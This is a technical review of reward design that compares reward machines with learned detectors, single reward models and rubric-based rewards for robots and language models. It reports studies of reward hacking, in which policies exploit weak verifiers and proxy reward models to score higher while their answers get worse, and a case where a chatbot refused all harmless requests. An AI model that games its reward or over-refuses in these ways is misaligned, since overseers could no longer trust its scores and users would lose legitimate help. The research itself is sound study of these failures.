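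In a fourth task, Colour Matching, a robot car had to touch the pillar of the colour named in an instruction. All three methods produced effective policies, although only TDM estimated the machine state well on trajectories from a random policy. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a touch counts, and the trained agents could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. Training with a true reward can therefore favour behaviour that makes the detectors more accurate. If the detectors also determine the reward, as in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* and *RM-VLM*, training may favour behaviour that makes them less accurate. For example, a Kitchen robot rewarded according to IBU's estimate would receive nearly the full reward for leaving a dirty house.

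The random label flips in *RM-VLM*, against which tracking probabilities helped, didn't test for this problem, because the experimenters drew each flip independently.

### The cost of using the whole history

TDM estimated the machine state more accurately than the other two methods in every domain. Its agents also learned about as fast as agents with access to the true labels, and finished with about as much reward. This complicates the dispute over modular rewards, because the most reliable way to use the detectors was to train a network on whole histories to predict the state of one particular machine, which has much in common with training a single reward model.

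TDM keeps some of the modularity. It outputs probabilities for named machine states, such as 0.9 for "waiting for green", and the rule that turns those states into reward is still explicit. An engineer can compare the estimate with the true machine state on recorded runs. But she can't tell from a wrong estimate whether the network misclassified a fall, failed to retain one, or never learned that falls matter.

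Reuse suffers more, because a TDM network trained for "red, then green" estimates the wrong thing for "green, then red". Its owner has to train the network again, though she might not need new labels, because she can run the new machine over the stored proposition labels to get new training targets. Li, Chen and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the data for TDM to learn, much as successes were too rare for the single reward model in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*.

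Naive and IBU can also use a general-purpose model as a detector without training it. In a small test on Traffic Light, GPT-4o identified the colour of the agent's cell from rendered images. With its answers, Naive and IBU estimated the machine state nearly as well as they did with detectors trained on true labels. TDM cannot use a general-purpose model this way, because it needs a model that already tracks the task.

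A compromise is to keep the detectors and learn only how to combine their outputs. For Colour Matching, the TDM network first predicted the propositions at each step, and further layers then combined these predictions with the history. Li, Chen and colleagues chose this design because it worked well with limited data. The detectors can still be tested and reused, and only the part that corrects for repeated errors is specific to the task.

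These experiments measure how well an agent can remember its progress when it is trained on the true reward. They don't show whether a reward computed from TDM's estimates would remain reliable if a policy were trained to maximize it.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, instead keeps the detectors separate. It uses IBU to track the machine state and learns the machine from the detectors' noisy output.

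The noise can be severe even when the detectors are good. In one of their examples, a robot delivers coffee in an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee detector has a sensitivity of 0.99 (it reports 99% of real events) and a specificity of 0.99 (it stays silent in 99% of other cases). When it reports coffee, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the report is right:

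(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the coffee reports are false because far more cells lack coffee than contain it. Parac and colleagues describe their noise levels by the posterior probability that a report is correct. To reach 0.8, their noisiest main setting, a detector would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% for an event this rare.

The learning procedure repeats three steps:

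1. From each noisy trace, a program draws ten definite versions by tossing a weighted coin for every proposition at every step.
2. ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples, looks for the machine with the lowest total cost. Longer machines cost more, and so does each example that the machine fails to explain. Ignoring a rare example is cheap, which stops the machine from growing to fit every detector error.
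3. The agent trains with this machine. If the machine's predictions of how episodes end drift too far from how they really end, ILASP learns a new machine and the policy starts again.

The third step assumes that someone knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, in failure or without a result. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide these labels. A single success model trains on the same kind of label, so both methods need a reliable judge of whole episodes, but Prob-IRM uses the labels to discover the steps of the task.

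Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and three tasks in which a ball must touch other moving balls in a given order. In the main experiments, they added noise only to the detectors for the first events each task required. Prob-IRM solved all six tasks with a posterior of 0.9. It finished with about the same reward as agents with a correct hand-written machine, though it often took longer to reach it. The exception was the longest office task, visiting four places in order, where it fell behind with a posterior of 0.8 because of one particularly hard set of maps.

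A recurrent policy with no machine, which also received the detectors' outputs, failed on all the office tasks and on the hardest ball task. It solved the two easier ball tasks, but more slowly than Prob-IRM. An older method that learns machines but treats every label as correct did well on most tasks without noise and much worse with noise. The recurrent policy's results support the use of an explicit memory, but they aren't a comparison between Prob-IRM and a learned reward model, because the recurrent network was part of the policy.

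With a posterior of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, did worse on four and mostly failed on five. Parać and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of clean examples, since the chance of recording a successful run without any detector error falls exponentially with the length of the task. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) tested the earlier version of the method in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. They added noise to all the relevant detectors for the coffee task and put the practical limit at a posterior of about 0.75. At 0.5, training didn't finish within 24 hours.

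Most of these experiments simulate a detector with a fixed error rate. One instead used learned classifiers, trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 scores were 0.95 for mail, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the robot must not touch. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than agents with the hand-written machine, but neither performed well. This is the paper's closest test of the design in dispute, and a correct rule wasn't enough to make up for weak detectors.

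In another test, a learned machine did better than the correct, hand-written one. When all the relevant detectors for the coffee task were noisy, the hand-written machine gradually accumulated probability in its "done" state and could end the episode too early. The learned machine accumulated it more slowly. A correct rule can therefore work badly with noisy detectors, and a rule that has adapted to the noise may describe the task less accurately.

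Prob-IRM has the same problem as the mining robot. In Parac and colleagues' example, a robot stands still at the coffee machine. After one report, the calculated probability that it has coffee is 0.65, and after three reports from the same cell it is 0.96, although nothing has changed. The consequences could be worse than in the mining task, because Prob-IRM calculates the policy's reward from these probabilities. If the office detector were perfect, going to the office would earn 0.65 after one report and 0.96 after three, so training would favour waiting. A robot could earn the same reward at a cell where the detector always reports coffee by mistake. Parac and colleagues say that the problem had minimal practical impact in their experiments, but they simulated the detector with a fixed error rate, so there was no such cell.

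The learned rule can also leave something out. If the robot can only reach the office by passing the coffee machine, every run that reaches the office has also collected coffee, and Prob-IRM learns the rule "reach the office". The same could happen to the box robot if the red box always stood on top of the green one. The learned machine would check only for green, and it would reward the wrong runs once someone placed the boxes side by side. An engineer who knows the instruction could spot the omission by reading the machine, since *red* wouldn't appear in it.

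### Whether a detector trained on reward means what its name says

All the detectors so far either learned from labels for their own propositions or came from a model already trained on the relevant words. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses neither. The agent is given the reward machine and receives images and rewards, but it has no labels linking images to propositions.

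They achieve this by writing the machine as matrices, so that the detectors and the machine form one network. The detector network turns an image into a vector pₜ with a probability for each symbol. Each symbol i has a matrix Mᵢ that describes how it moves the machine, and a further matrix Mᵣ links machine states to rewards:

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] × (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ), rₜ = qₜ Mᵣ.

The vector qₜ holds the probability of each machine state, and its update has the same form as IBU. Because every operation is differentiable, a training algorithm can compare the predicted rewards with the real ones and pass the error back to the detectors. If the matrices are also trainable, the network learns the automaton from data too. A temperature setting then pushes the matrix entries towards 0 or 1, so the result approaches an ordinary machine. Umili and colleagues report that agents trained this way outperform deep reinforcement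 learning methods that can't use prior knowledge of the task.

However, the rewards may not determine what each symbol means. In one example, an agent on a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell has to visit everything except the gem, in any order. If the "lava" detector fires on the pickaxe and the "pickaxe" detector fires on the lava, every predicted reward is still correct, because the rule treats the two the same way.

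In this example, the three required items can exchange names in 3! = 6 ways. The rule ignores the gem and the empty cells, so each can have either of the two remaining names, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 ways. All 6 × 4 = 24 assignments predict every reward correctly, but only one is intended. Umili and colleagues call the other 23 assignments reasoning shortcuts. They call a shortcut unremovable if it would remain even with every possible observation, and they give an algorithm that finds all unremovable shortcuts from the rule alone.

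The swap does no harm in the original task, but it matters once someone reuses the detectors or reads their output. Under the new rule "never touch the lava", the agent would avoid the pickaxe and walk into the lava. A log entry of "lava: not visited" would be false, even though the reward model had a perfect record.

A rule that gives its propositions different roles allows fewer such swaps. In the box task, red has to come before green, so swapping the two detectors would predict the wrong reward for a run in the wrong order. The *dropped* detector is less certain to keep its intended meaning. If the only evidence is that some runs earned nothing, it may learn to fire on anything that made people reject a run, such as a scratched table. This could improve the reward by filling a specification gap, but an engineer who read "never dropped: violated" could no longer conclude that a box had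 fallen.

If the network learns the automaton as well as the detectors, even an ordered rule can't determine which symbol each detector represents. Swapping two symbols in both the detectors and the automaton's matrices would leave every predicted reward unchanged. A proposition learned only from reward therefore means whatever helps predict the reward, and its name is a guess until someone checks it. For the lava and the pickaxe, one labelled picture of each would reveal a swap. For *dropped*, the labelled examples would have to include runs that failed for other reasons.

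## Single reward models against checklists in language-model training

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, where the reward is for a written answer instead of a robot's trace. The reward can come from a single reward model or from a rubric. With a rubric, a verifier takes the place of the detectors. The verifier, usually another language model, checks the answer against each criterion separately, and an aggregation rule turns the results into a reward.

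Experiments with rubrics test the effect of splitting a judgement into small named parts, but they usually combine those parts in a weighted sum that ignores order, so they don't test temporal rules. A rubric for the box task might ask whether the robot lifted the red box, lifted the green box and dropped neither. It would give the same score whichever box the robot lifted first, unless someone added a question about order.

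### Rewards that depend on the order of tool calls

Order matters more for language agents, which work by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, train such an agent with temporal logic. Their trace is the list of tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position. A typical constraint is □(*search* → ◇*cite*), which requires a citation after every search. Each constraint has a weight, and the score for a trace is

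1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints).

The weights are 4 for the overall order of calls, 3 for the order of a particular pair, 3 for the number of calls, 2 for choosing the right branch, 1.5 for arguments copied from the prompt and 1 for exact arguments. Suppose a task has one constraint of each kind, and an agent makes all the right calls but swaps two of them. If this violates both order constraints, the agent scores 1 − 7/14.5, or about 0.52.

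Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 synthetic tasks with arithmetic tools. Half the reward came from the temporal score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer, and a quarter from the trace's similarity to a reference. On 39 tasks whose patterns were absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and the average temporal score from 0.63 to 0.80. On the full benchmark of 360 tasks, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

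These gains can't be credited to the temporal rules alone. The similarity term also rewards the right order, and the main experiments don't include a run without the temporal score or one with a learned reward model. The relocation objection has little force here, because the propositions are exact. A program reads them from the log of calls, so no classifier is needed to tell whether the agent called a tool.

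The benchmark shows how much a judge of final answers can miss. Without extra training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but satisfied only 15.3% of the constraints on overall order. Whether this matters depends on the task. Elkoussy and Perez trace some violations to agents that issue calls in parallel when the rule requires them in sequence, which may not matter to a user who only wants the right number. In their example of a procedure that is part of a correct answer, an agent must check for contraindications before recommending a drug, and a hospital would care if it didn't.

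Detection became much harder when Elkoussy and Perez tested whether an answer rested on evidence. Their rule requires every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. A program found that 20.9% of answers met the rule, whereas a language-model judge that read the whole trace classified only 6.4% as supported. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces. These figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both tests, while about 4% satisfied the judge but failed the rule. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's inference that meeting the rule is necessary but not sufficient to satisfy the judge. A refusal to answer also passes the rule, because it names nothing that needs support.

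Other designs for language agents contain parts of a reward machine:

- *From History to State* (2026) uses a tracker that records which subgoal the agent has reached. Fixed rules reward progress and penalise steps that undo it, and the rules may not consult a language-model judge.
- *StateAlign* (2026) ends the episode with zero reward if the agent acts before it has obtained the information it needs. This amounts to a machine with the states "information missing" and "information obtained".
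- *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) rewards agents that operate a phone when their steps match generated milestones, whose quality human raters judged partly by their logical order.
- *TRCA* (2026) applies rubric items to each step of a long task. The items cover useful evidence, invalid actions and progress in carrying out the task.

In work on reasoning, AutoRubric-R1V extracts ordered checklists from successful attempts at a problem, according to the rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) used formal rules to rank answers. It converted each answer into a controller for an autonomous system and checked the controller against a set of specifications. The answer whose controller satisfied more specifications became the preferred one in the training data.

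Rewarding each step does not always improve performance. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports that naively designed rewards for each turn lowered performance on customer-service tasks by up to 14 percentage points. With rewards redesigned using data on which turns distinguished good runs from bad ones, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 58.0% to 69.5%.

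No published experiment appears to have compared a language agent trained on learned detectors under an explicit temporal rule with one trained on a single reward model. The direct comparisons in language-model training are between single reward models and checklists that do not specify an order.

### How far a policy can optimise a single reward model

Single reward models have a longer record, and their best-known weakness appears when a policy is optimised too hard against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion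 parameters, on these labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was ordinary reinforcement learning. They measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, these formulas fitted the results:

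- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The positive constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Under both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 candidate answers and return to its starting level at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

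Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

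Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never drop. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the drop to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

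Collecting fresh labels during training should delay the fall in gold score. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Their setup also leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want, so real quality could start to fall before the gold score does.

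One remedy is to train several reward models and give a high reward only when they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used a similar gold-model setup and found that taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, reduced overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles did not eliminate it, because their members often made the same mistakes and a policy could exploit all of them at once. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in their final training. Shared errors limit ensembles for the same reason that they defeat a rule requiring three consecutive reports from one detector.

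The gold-model method is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. It increases the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and reports that a formula based on √(log M) fits well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. If the reward gain were proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40%.

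Since 2025, many new reward models have written out an analysis before giving a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents one that writes principles suited to the question, then critiques the answers against them. Another, *RM-R1* (2025), writes its own rubric for conversational questions and works out its own solution to reasoning problems before it judges the answers. The written analysis makes these models more like checklists, because a reader can see criteria in it. But the model may choose different criteria each time, and no fixed rule determines how they produce the final score.

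Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the source of a reward matters less than the fact that all such rewards compress many qualities of an answer into a few numbers. A sound answer and a fabricated one can therefore receive the same reward, whether it comes from a learned score or a verifier's verdict. On this view, a checklist changes which answers get the same score, but a strong policy can still learn to produce bad answers that score well.

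### Fitted weights for rules about refusals

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI give a chatbot detailed rules about refusing requests. For example, it should refuse a request for criminal advice with a short apology and a statement that it can't help, without moralising. It should properly answer a request to classify a hateful text, because classifying such a text differs from writing one.

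They break these rules into propositions such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticises the user's request". A language model, which they call the grader, answers yes or no about each, and its probability for "yes" becomes a feature φᵢ. Further features combine several propositions into classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable". The total reward is

R = R_model + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

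where R_model is the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the right response is to comply, to refuse briefly or to refuse with sympathy.

Mu and colleagues fit the weights wᵢ to pairs of synthetic answers whose correct ranking follows from the rules. For each pair, the loss is the larger of 0 and 1 + R(worse) − R(better). If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and fitting pushes the scores apart until the better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The only new human labels were for 518 answers, and the researchers used those labels to tune the grader's prompts.

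The study compared three chatbots. One was trained only on helpfulness data, one had a reward model that also included human safety comparisons, and one used the rules on top of the helpfulness model. Researchers who knew the policy judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. F1 here combines the two percentages in the preceding columns.

| Training | No unsafe content (%) | No needless refusal (%) | F1 |
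|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The 5.4-point lead over human safety data is several times its standard error, but the 1.3-point lead over helpfulness data alone could easily be chance, since the standard errors of the two scores are 0.7 and 0.8. The human-data chatbot scored higher for safety on a separate set of unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard, an outside classifier, rated 98.8% of its answers as safe, against 95.2% for the chatbot trained with the rules.

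The human safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. In the first training run, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the safety comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals. Mu and colleagues had to take an extra step to repair the data. This supports the defenders' point that a written rule is easier to communicate than a balanced set of examples. It also suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from data quality, which further work could improve.

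The rules work only as well as the grader. On answers the researchers had labelled, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, the next two sizes 74.8% and 68.1%, and the smallest 43.8%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests but were about equally safe. The critic's claim that everything depends on the detectors therefore held even for propositions as simple as whether a text contains an apology, although the largest grader's accuracy shows that the difficulty is manageable for such propositions.

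The experiment added rules to a reward model, so it doesn't test whether rules can replace one. When Mu and colleagues left out the reward model's score on safety-related prompts, needless refusals increased slightly. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says that the method has been part of the company's safety training since the launch of GPT-4.

### A new checklist for every instruction

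Refusal rules stay the same across prompts, but most requests have their own requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations. They first generate several answers of varying quality to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then lists the ways an answer could fail, turns these into requirements, and rates the importance of each from 0 to 100.

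The same model then acts as the verifier. It rates an answer on each requirement from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such ratings to reduce noise. Where a program can check a requirement exactly, such as whether the text contains a given word, the method averages the program's result with the verifier's rating. The final score is a weighted average over all the requirements. Direct preference optimisation then trains a smaller model on pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred.

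In one example, a checklist helped the 72-billion-parameter model tell a good answer from a bad one. The instruction asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One answer was correct, and the other started in Spanish but broke down into fragments of other languages. The model gave both answers 100 when it scored them overall, but 95.2 and 0 when it used the checklist. A program's check also gave both 100, so the improvement came from the checklist's narrower questions.

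The researchers compared checklist training with training on scores from three other sources: Skywork, a single reward model; ArmoRM, a trained model that mixes several rewards; and the 72-billion-parameter model, which gave overall scores. All the runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same instructions. The table shows the average of four accuracy scores for IFEval, the share of requirements met for InFoBench, and the share of prompts with every constraint met for FollowBench. For Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, it shows win rates against a reference model, with the AlpacaEval rates corrected for answer length.

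| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Overall score from the 72B model | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The title is stronger than these results support. Checklist training was the only method that improved every benchmark, but Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, as did ArmoRM on AlpacaEval. The three benchmarks where checklist training did best measure whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which is also what a checklist rewards. The other two use general requests, which may leave out much of what makes an answer good.

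The comparison between checklists and the overall score is the cleanest, because both use the same judge with nearly the same prompt. Checklists led on all five benchmarks, by 3.4 to 8.0 points. Programs account for only part of this lead, since checklists without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, well above the overall score's 70.3. Checklist training also had other advantages, as the judge gave 25 ratings for each requirement instead of 25 for the whole answer, and the experimenters selected training pairs by their differences on individual requirements. Even so, the result is good evidence that the same model judges better when asked narrower questions.

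The comparison with trained reward models is less controlled. Skywork has 27 billion parameters and ArmoRM 8 billion, while the checklist method used a judge with 72 billion. Skywork and ArmoRM were also trained by other groups on other data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of model size and training data.

Checklist training helped most with requirements on content, such as an instruction to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. On FollowBench prompts of this kind, it raised the share for which the model met every constraint from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with the Skywork reward model lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a checklist makes the model attend to the whole instruction.

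The way the checklist was written also affected the results. The FollowBench score was 75.3 when the 72-billion-parameter model saw sample answers before writing checklists, and 72.8 when it saw only the instruction. In the early experiments, policies also learned to score well by producing overviews instead of the requested text, so the experimenters added a general requirement to every checklist. An engineer can add a requirement like this without retraining a reward model, but only after someone notices that it is missing.

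On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward picks the answer that people preferred in recorded comparisons, ArmoRM scored 96.9% in ordinary chat and 90.5% in safety, while checklists scored 90.0% and 71.4%. Yet checklists were the better source of training data on four of the five benchmarks, which is another reason not to judge either design by its scores on recorded data alone.

Checklists also take more computing time. Grading the answers took about 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors with 25 ratings per requirement, and 40 hours with five. Using five ratings worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench.

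### Adding up verdicts or giving one score

An explicit aggregation rule is supposed to be one reason a decomposed reward is better. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, tests that rule separately from the rubric by comparing two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. They train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science. A stronger language model wrote the rubric for each question with the help of a reference answer.

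With explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict cⱼ on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts with fixed weights wⱼ:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1 and an answer fails only the second, the reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and their importance but returns an overall rating from 1 to 10.

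The best version outperformed a judge that rated answers without a rubric, with relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Training with rubrics should suit HealthBench particularly well because it grades answers with physician-written rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was smaller, is a more independent test because its grading uses no rubric. Similarly, in the checklist results, decomposition helped most on benchmarks that count explicit requirements.

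Implicit aggregation did better overall than the weighted sum. The named criteria therefore improved the reward, but combining them with an explicit formula did not improve it further. One likely reason is that fixed weights can't adapt to the answer. A missing warning about a drug's side effects may be trivial in one answer and ruin another, and a judge given the whole answer can weigh the omission accordingly.

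The same flexibility is the main strength of a single reward model, which needs no vocabulary fixed in advance. People who compare two answers may prefer one for its clarity or tact without being able to name the reason, and a model trained on their choices can learn to reward those qualities. Skywork's lead on the general benchmarks is consistent with this. But a model may also learn to reward qualities that nobody wanted. Training on Skywork raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points, but by only 5.3 points after correcting for length, which suggests that longer answers produced much of the apparent gain. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style increased the gain from 3.8 to 7.5 points, so superficial features don't explain all of Skywork's advantage.

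A judge that sees the rubric but gives a single score has some strengths of both designs. Developers can inspect the criteria, and the judge can also respond to qualities that the rubric omits. However, developers lose the record of which criteria an answer met and the guarantee that the reward follows from them. An engineer could ask the judge for separate verdicts afterwards, but the overall score might not have been based on them.

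## How trained models exploit checklist rewards

Gao and colleagues found that when a policy trains for long enough against a single reward model, its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Several experiments in 2026 found the same pattern with rubrics. A rubric reward has written criteria, a verdict on each criterion, and a formula that combines the verdicts, so these experiments could also look for the part at fault. The criteria may omit something that matters, which is a specification gap. The verifier may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, which corresponds to a detector error. The formula may let an answer make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones.

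All the experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One language model verified the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, later judged the same answers on the same criteria. The reward formula was also the same, so any gap between the two rewards came from the verdicts.

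The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of verdicts in both domains.

To track wrongful credit, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

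exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously. If the new credits have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the panel rejects only the first, the rate is 3/6, or 50%.

Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

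A rising exploitation rate doesn't prove exploitation, because the measure leaves out credits that the policy already had. Suppose an answer set has 100 unmet criteria and the verifier wrongly credits a random 5% of them at each checkpoint, so about five false credits are new each time. If the policy also learns to meet ten more criteria, the rate is about a third. Once the policy stops learning, the rate is 100%, even though the verifier is no worse and the policy isn't exploiting it. Some of the rise under the weak verifier could therefore reflect slower learning.

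The two rewards are better evidence of exploitation, because the weak verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which random errors wouldn't produce. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier improved until the end. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same exploitation pattern when trained with the weak verifier. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

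They also collected 53,447 wrongful credits from the four main runs and had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each. The descriptions fell into six types.

| What the verifier did | Share of wrongful credits (%) |
|---|---|
| Credited a criterion with two parts when the answer met only one | 32.9 |
| Credited a required list with items missing | 3.1 |
| Inferred a claim that the answer never made | 17.9 |
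| Credited a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6 |
| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3 |
| Credited the right general topic instead of the precise claim | 21.1 |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. So the policies seem to have produced more of the ordinary mistakes rather than unusual ones.

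About a third of the errors involve a criterion that contains an "and". A designer could split "recommends urgent care and explains why" into two criteria and use a formula to check that both hold, as a reward machine already does. Splitting wouldn't help much with inferred claims or loose matches to a topic, because those errors are about what satisfies a single proposition.

With a single reward model, researchers could still have seen the score rise while stronger judges' ratings levelled off. But they would have had no individual verdicts to sort into types, and so no reason to suspect compound criteria in particular.

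The written rubric also made it possible to detect trouble without a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less probability the policy assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. Within each run, the gap narrowed as the panel's reward rose, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 in magnitude. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the weak verifier's own reward didn't indicate that training should stop. The check requires written criteria, which a single reward model doesn't have.

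The exploitation rate would be easy to compute for a reward machine by comparing each detector's new detections with true labels. But a false detection could do more harm in a reward machine than in a weighted sum, because it can put the machine in the wrong state, while a false credit in a weighted sum adds only that criterion's share of the reward.

### What the criteria leave out

The strong verifier's medical run also had a problem that better verdicts couldn't fix. The three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

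Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding material and seldom penalise it. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require something to be absent, or require the judge to check that a claim is true, carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and they did not test the explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

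The bias toward presence criteria also explains how the same policy could keep improving on HealthBench, where those criteria carry 76.1% of the rubric weight. A second rubric with the same bias can't reveal a specification gap in the first.

Judging without a rubric is also difficult, because the judge must decide how much extra length a more complete answer justifies. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna favoured the untrained model in 90.3% of its decided pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1.2%. The finding that training made answers worse is therefore fairly secure for medicine, but in science it depends on the judge.

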